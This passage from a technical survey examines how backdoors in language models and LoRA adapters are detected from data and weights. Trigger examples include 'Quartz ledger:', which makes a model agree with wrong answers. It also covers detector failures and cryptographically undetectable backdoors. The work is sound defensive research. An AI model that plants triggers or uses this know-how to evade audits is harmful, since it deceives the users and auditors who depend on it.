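We can combine the threshold with Seddik and Seddik's formulas to see whether a working attack must be visible. The formulas give the whitened trigger length α that an attack needs for a 90% success rate when a share π of one class is poisoned. With classes of equal size, such an attack adds about πα² to the largest eigenvalue of the poisoned class.

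| Share poisoned | Added eigenvalue, linear model | Added eigenvalue, with the squared term | Examples per feature needed to detect the attack on the squared-term model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2 | 0.36 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 6.2 | 0.11 | 80 |
| 0.01% | 6.3 | 0.035 | 800 |

For the linear model, the added eigenvalue is about 6 whatever share of the examples is poisoned, because an attacker who poisons fewer examples needs a longer trigger. This exceeds the threshold unless the class has nearly 40 times as many features as examples. So if every poisoned example carries the whole trigger and the auditor knows the clean covariance, an effective attack on a linear model is usually detectable. The calculation relies on the poisoned examples having a shared shift, so it does not cover split triggers, which don't produce one.

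With the squared term, the attack can succeed while leaving a much smaller trace in the raw features. A model that learns its own features may therefore respond to a trigger that a spectral test on those raw features would miss.

### Moving to learned representations

For images and text, defenders usually apply the test to activations inside the trained network. Tran and colleagues argue that training tends to amplify the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label. The poisoned examples are then much further from the clean ones in a later layer than in the pixels. In the earlier example with the squared term, u·x might differ between clean and triggered inputs by only a few standard deviations, but its square would differ by much more.

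The argument assumes that the network represents poisoned examples similarly to each other and differently from clean examples with the same label. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which deals with models that many participants train jointly, still relies on this assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues call the assumption latent separability and list it among those that an informed attacker can violate.

Clean examples can also form unusual groups. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class called "pets". Their test still worked, leaving at most six poisoned images in any of the 16 experiments with that class. However, one of the paper's NeurIPS 2018 reviewers objected in a published review that they had not tested whether harmless outliers could mislead the algorithm. The pets class, made of two large, familiar groups, is a much easier case than fifty legitimate newsletters that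 look like spam.

Recent work has applied the test to models that write or classify code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack configuration succeeded 100% of the time, even at a 1% poisoning rate. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) warns that representations of code are more varied than those in the original image experiments, so the trace of a backdoor may not lie along a single direction. A defender would then have to examine several singular vectors, as with triggers split between groups.

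Small shares of poison remain difficult too. *GradSentry* (2026), which filters data for fine-tuning language models, criticizes methods that compare examples with each other because they need enough data and work less well when clean examples greatly outnumber poisoned ones. It instead computes a separate gradient for each example, which shows how that example would change the model's output layer. It then measures how evenly the gradient's largest singular values are spread and removes the examples with the most even spread.

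Requiring two tests to agree does not necessarily help. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines a spectral test with a test that clusters representations, for use on medical images. In the one run where it analyses the trade-off between missed poison and false alarms, flagging only examples that both tests selected missed more poison than clustering alone and did not reduce the share of false alarms. The evaluation used artificially poisoned public datasets and no attacks designed to evade the tests, so it is weak evidence of how well they work against an attacker who knows which test the defender will run.

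All these methods need the training examples, which auditors often don't have. An auditor who has two versions of a model can instead compute singular vectors from the difference between the versions' weights.

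## Reading triggers from the weights of fine-tuned neural networks

Many of the language models people download are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained a published base model further for a particular task. Subtracting a base model's weight matrix from the corresponding matrix in the fine-tuned model gives ΔW, the change made by fine-tuning. ΔW resembles the excess weight of a suspect spam filter, but it also contains everything the model learned about its legitimate task. The auditor therefore also needs fine-tuned versions of the same base model without hidden triggers, to find out what ordinary training changes.

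ΔW is also harder to read than a list of word weights. Except at the very start of the network, the matrices multiply features that earlier layers have computed, so they have no separate entry for "feldspar".

### The word-embedding table

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in an embedding table that has one row of numbers per token. If "feldspar" is a single token, the model uses its row only when the word appears, so a change to the row affects no other text. Similarly, a change to the spam filter's weight on "feldspar" affects only messages that contain the word.

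*Fine-mixing* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used this to clean up fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model. According to Khilar, its scoring method, E-PUR, measures how far each token's row moved during fine-tuning and divides that distance by the logarithm of the token's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1. The method then resets the outlying rows.

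Common tokens need this correction because training updates their rows more often, so even fine-tuning without a hidden trigger tends to move them further. The logarithm corrects much less than the inspection test for the spam filter, which divided by the expected number of emails itself. A token that occurs 10,000 times gets the same score as one that occurs ten times if its row moves only four times as far.

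E-PUR has nothing to measure if fine-tuning leaves the embedding table unchanged. Khilar deliberately kept the table fixed in every model, so any trace of the trigger had to be in the later layers.

### Scoring a token in the later layers

Each layer of a modern language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts start by multiplying the incoming vectors by several matrices. For each part of each layer, Khilar defines the salience of token k as

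σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the part's input matrices

where x(k) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches the layer, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect model and a clean fine-tune, not the base model.

In a spam filter, ΔW would be the single row d of excess weights, and x(k) would have a 1 for word k and a 0 for every other word. The salience would then be |dₖ|, the size of the excess weight on word k. The formula therefore extends the earlier comparison of word weights to networks.

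Overlap between token vectors complicates the search for triggers. Suppose poisoning adds to a matrix a term that responds only to the direction of the vector for "ledger" and gives "ledger" a salience of 3. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.6 with that direction then gets a salience of 1.8. Khilar found that a trigger token's closest competitors were its own spelling variants, such as "Protocol" for "protocol".

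A token's vector also changes from layer to layer. To measure it at a given layer, the auditor runs the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token, and averages the token's vectors that reach that layer. Using the token's row from the embedding table at every layer instead worked equally well for ordinary backdoors, but less well when the trace lay deeper in the network. Across twelve models of both kinds, the auditor recovered ten triggers with the averaged vectors and seven with the embedding rows.

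Raw salience is a poor guide, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. When Khilar scored all tokens in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore standardizes each token's score as

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's salience over pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models give ten pairs.

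For example, suppose "city" has a salience of 5 in the suspect model and "ledger" has a salience of 3. If "city" averages 4.8 across the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 0.4, its standardized score is only 0.5. If "ledger" averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardized score is 14. In a test on three poisoned models, ranking tokens by standardized score put a trigger token first in all three, while ranking by raw score did so in none.

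Five clean models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation for each of 49,152 tokens. The inspection test for the spam filter had the same problem. Khilar limits it by raising the smallest 20% of the standard deviations to a common minimum, so a token can't score highly just because its values happened to vary little across the clean models.

The final rule takes each token's highest score across both parts of five early layers. It then reports the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

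### Fourteen models with six triggers

Khilar finalized the scoring method before inventing the triggers for the main test. One trigger was "Quartz ledger:", placed before a question about a capital city. The model answered about 88% of questions correctly without the trigger, but agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested when it was present.

The training data also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", after which the model had to answer honestly. The model therefore had to learn the combination of "Quartz" and "ledger", as a spam filter with an interaction term could. The individual words still left a trace in the weights, perhaps because the early layers have to pick out each word before later layers can combine them.

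The rule correctly identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, two small language models with different designs. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the rule identified "ledger" from the whole vocabulary. In an earlier test, the method recovered all six triggers even though the clean models were fine-tuned on a task unrelated to the suspect model's.

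Khilar trained several models with each trigger, so the fourteen models shared only six triggers. Even if the results were independent, a method that failed one time in five would have about a 4% chance of succeeding fourteen times in a row. The GPT-2 test was also not fully held out, because Khilar had used its triggers when deciding which layers to scan.

An auditor can also use these scores to check whether a model has a backdoor, by setting a cut-off just above the highest score of a clean model. At first, this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. As with the spam filter, the weights had to be put on the same scale before they could be compared. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical clean size removed the false alarms, and the cut-off still caught every backdoor in that test.

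When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, whereas resetting the suspicious weights in a linear filter would remove a planted trigger. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. The score therefore finds something that accompanies the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes it work.

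Knowing the token still helps to block the attack. In the models used for development, editing six early layers to stop them responding to the recovered token lowered average attack success from 100% to 14%. Resetting had probably failed because the base weights still passed the token on to later layers. Deleting the token from each prompt worked at least as well as the edit, with attack success of 5% in six models, compared with 10% for the edit. One further round of training on clean data left attack success at 99%.

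The evidence comes from one independent author, who tested models with at most half a billion parameters on a synthetic task. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, far more than in many poisoning attacks. Khilar also found that attackers who knew the test could defeat it.

### Classifying whole models by their weights

Most other detectors that work from weights classify a model as clean or poisoned without identifying the trigger. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe an early example in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They trained a logistic regression on many clean and poisoned networks to detect the poisoned ones, using every weight in a network as a feature.

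Huster and colleagues' data included several rounds of TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors, with 120 to 288 training models in each round. Their method selects the 25 most informative weight matrices or vectors, then the 1,000 most informative individual weights. They report that a linear boundary separated clean from poisoned models in most of the detection problems they tried.

Huster and colleagues found that a simpler test, average weight size, did no better than guessing at identifying poisoned networks in a TrojAI image-classification round, even though a network that must react strongly to a small trigger might have larger weights overall. Using the size of each weight matrix separately gave 64% accuracy. A single heavy weight noticeably lengthens the weight vector of a small spam filter, but in networks with millions of weights, overall weight size can vary for many other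 reasons.

The weights also had to be made comparable between networks. Networks trained from different random starting points can compute the same features in a different order, so their weights do not line up, as with random Fourier features. Sorting the weights within each matrix loses their positions but makes them comparable, and it helped greatly for networks trained from scratch. For networks fine-tuned from a common base, sorting slightly reduced performance, and subtracting the base weights and rescaling each matrix worked better.

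This approach needs a collection of models already known to be poisoned, whereas Khilar's needs only clean ones. According to Khilar, Huster and colleagues also observed that weight analysis may fail to detect poisoning in models with spare capacity. Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity is an exact version of this idea for linear models.

### Adapters and their singular values

Many people now share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters. LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product BA to a frozen base matrix. This product is the weight change ΔW, so an auditor can compute it from the adapter file without subtracting the base weights. The number of rows in A, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have.

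Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for changes concentrated in a single direction. They reason that a backdoor often links a simple trigger to a simple response, which one strong direction could encode. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they compute five numbers:

- the largest singular value of ΔW, which is the most that ΔW can stretch a vector of length 1
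- the overall size of ΔW
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are extreme

For example, if the singular values are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the largest share is 0.5 and the entropy is 1.39. If all five values are equal, the largest share is 0.2 and the entropy is 1.61.

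A logistic regression combines the twenty numbers. For each of three base models with two to three billion parameters, the researchers calibrated it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It then correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters. Overall size was again the least useful of the five numbers, and the most useful one differed between base models.

The calibration and test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:", so the perfect score shows that the detector detects attacks like those used to calibrate it. With only fifty clean adapters, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. If one adapter in 1,000 on a public site is poisoned, even with a 1% false-alarm rate about ten of every eleven flagged adapters would be clean.

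*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found a different trace in adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The adapters classified prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another model, and the trigger made them label an attack as harmless. The best detector measured how much the size of the weight change varied across an adapter's 196 matrices. It perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, while most measures of concentration did little better than guessing.

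In Lelle's data, the average entropy of the MLP changes separated the groups well and was lower for poisoned adapters, as the concentration idea predicts. Lelle's conclusion that backdoors do not concentrate in a few directions is therefore too strong. The two studies also examined different weights, since Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked only at attention. In Lelle's data, poisoning enlarged the attention changes by only 0.4% to 1.4%, compared with 1.9% to 2.9% for the MLP changes.

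Lelle's cut-off was the highest value among the four clean adapters. Another clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it, so the "no false alarms" result is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

A third use of singular values is to monitor a model while it runs. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan flag suspicious prompts using the singular directions of the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. Khilar reports that the method caught between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts, with false alarms on at most 1% of others. Results varied a lot between models when the researchers did not subtract the base weights. The method requires running the suspect model and can detect only behaviour that appears in its calibration data.

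### Attacks the detector has not seen

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested whether adapter detectors work on new attacks. They used a public collection of 13,300 adapters, mostly for the base model Llama-2-7B. Their own detector summarizes the singular values separately for each attention head (one of the parallel units inside attention) in every layer, then applies logistic regression.

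The detectors were trained on three attacks and tested on a fourth. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned adapter higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. PEFTGuard is an earlier detector that feeds the adapter's raw weights into a neural network.

| Attack left out of training | Pitzalis and colleagues | PEFTGuard | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues |
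|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Inserted rare word | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new detector, because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped PEFTGuard's training after 24 hours. They also probably tested an earlier version of the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, since they describe it as using five numbers per adapter rather than twenty. Still, the results near or below 0.5 show that a detector can score perfectly on familiar attacks and do poorly on others.

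Z-PEFT also performs poorly in some cases. On an attack based on a set of toxic instructions, its AUC was 0.64. When the researchers left AdaLoRA, a variant that divides the rank unevenly among the matrices, out of the training data and then tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.26, which means that clean adapters usually scored as more suspicious than poisoned ones. The pattern of poisoning that the detector had learned from ordinary LoRA adapters did not carry over to AdaLoRA. Neither this study nor that of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested against attackers who adapt to the detector.

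### Larger models

Lelle repeated the adapter experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family. The attack became easier, and the trace in the weights almost disappeared.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with 5 poisoned examples | 0% | 26% |
| Attack success with 15 poisoned examples | 31% | 96% |
| Average shift in the detection statistic (millionths) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
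| Standard deviation among clean adapters (millionths) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

None of the nineteen statistics that Lelle tried reached an AUC of 0.70 on the larger model. The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, affected the statistic more than the poison did.

The comparison is not quite fair, because six of the nineteen poisoned adapters for the larger model were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and in most of these six the backdoor rarely worked. But the three adapters trained on fifteen poisoned examples had almost perfect backdoors, and their average statistic was the same as the clean adapters'.

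The final weights of a linear model trained to the minimum with an L2 penalty do not depend on its starting weights, but neural networks without hidden triggers can have different weights even when trained on identical data. Auditors therefore need more reference models to learn what is normal.

Lelle suggests that the larger model needs smaller weight changes because its existing features already suit the task. The linear calculations show how existing features could also help an attacker. If a trigger already moves an internal feature by a large amount, a small excess weight on that feature is enough to produce the required shift. Seddik and Seddik's easier attack on learned features worked in a similar way.

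Other evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. TrojAI's final report, as Khilar quotes it, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Pitzalis and colleagues, however, achieved an AUC of 0.998 with Llama-2-13B. Their detector learned from many labelled poisoned adapters and was tested on the same attack. An attack can still leave a detectable trace in a larger model's weights, but a detector may need many more features and examples of the attack to find it.

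Lelle also tested a detector that runs the adapter with a range of prefixes and checks for unusual changes in its answers. Using the cut-off from the smaller model, the detector flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on the larger one and did not flag the one clean adapter. Lelle therefore recommends running the model when its size makes the weights hard to read.

### What the network learns from a trigger phrase

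The trigger in Lelle's main experiments was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. After training with enough poisoned examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reacted to almost any reference to an RFC, with an average success rate of 96%. Similar references to other standards worked only 17% of the time. The network relied mostly on one rare token rather than the whole phrase, much as a linear filter would put its weight on "feldspar".

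Llama 3.2 1B, a model from another family, learned a different trigger from the same poisoned data. In the two adapters where the attack worked well, prefixes beginning with "per" triggered the backdoor about 90% of the time, even when they didn't mention an RFC. Other prefixes triggered it about 5% of the time. "Per" is a common word, so this backdoor would also affect ordinary prompts that begin with it. The adapters still classified about 96% of test prompts without a trigger correctly, so their average accuracy hardly revealed the problem.

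A longer trigger made of ordinary words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", produced a feature that depended on several tokens together. The attack was less reliable, with an average success rate of 79% after 25 poisoned examples. Lelle's prefix test also worked poorly on this trigger when none of the test prefixes resembled it.

The largest weight changes do not show where the network carries out the trigger. Poisoning changed each MLP's input matrices more than its output matrix. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter while replacing the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter. Doing this for the MLP output matrices in four middle-to-late layers lowered attack success from 73% to 3%, while doing it for one of the more heavily changed input matrices lowered it to 10% at best. In Khilar's reset experiment on much smaller models, too, the weights that revealed the trigger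 were not the ones that kept it working.

### Backdoors that come from training

By Kaneko's theorem, an auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn any trigger rule that enters training only through labels. The proof uses the attacker's training procedure, which takes labelled examples and returns a model. Running this model on a new input shows whether the backdoor responds, which predicts whether the input is a trigger. Training the model and running it on new inputs therefore form a learning algorithm for the trigger rule.

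The algorithm is wrong on exactly the same inputs as the backdoor. If the backdoor responds to 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs, the algorithm identifies those 95% of triggers and wrongly flags the same 2% of other inputs. It also follows that this kind of poisoning can't efficiently install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of sixteen numbers from 0 to 1,023. One secret rule made a list a trigger if the number in a particular position was at least 512. For the other rule, the attacker multiplied the sixteen numbers by secret weights and added them up, and the list was a trigger if the sum's remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. Without the remainder step, this second rule would be a linear classifier. The remainder returns to zero each time the sum reaches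 a multiple of 1,024, so a higher sum doesn't make a trigger more likely.

With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models applied the one-position rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Auditors who trained the same base models on equally many labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. For the secret sum, both the poisoned models and the auditors' models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The poisoned models had memorized many of their training examples but had not learned the rule. Since there are only sixteen numbers, this failure shows a limit of the usual training method and does not show that the rule is too hard for every efficient algorithm.

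Another experiment used triggers that required up to ten different strings to appear together. The auditor and the attacker needed similar numbers of examples to learn the rule. Kaneko then gave the auditor no known triggers. Instead, an existing search method proposed likely ones, and the auditor ran the backdoored model to label them. This worked almost as well for one or two strings and needed more examples for three to eight. For ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

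### Whether the origin of a backdoor matters

Kaneko's theorem does not contradict the proofs of undetectability, because it excludes the method they use. In the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues, the supplier hides a key in the random numbers of the first layer. Kaneko also cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who write cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use. An auditor can read all of those weights and still have no efficient way to find an input that sets off the backdoor.

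The theorem assumes an auditor who already has labelled triggers, while the undetectability proofs concern an auditor who has none. This difference matters for the copied pottery newsletters. Anyone could learn the "feldspar" rule from them, but they would produce a filter identical to an honest one.

Khilar's recovery of triggers from weights is better described as separate evidence than as an example of Kaneko's claim in practice, which is how Khilar presents it. Khilar's auditor has no trigger examples, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The two results are compatible, but neither implies the other.

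The theorem also requires the poisoned examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. So it does not cover the attacks on malware detectors in which the trigger appeared only in harmless, correctly labelled apps during training and in malware after training.

The main difficulty for someone who downloads an adapter is knowing how its weights were produced. The uploader may have trained it on poisoned data or edited the weights by hand, and the file does not prove which. An auditor who has the training data and a public random seed could rerun the fine-tuning and compare the weights.
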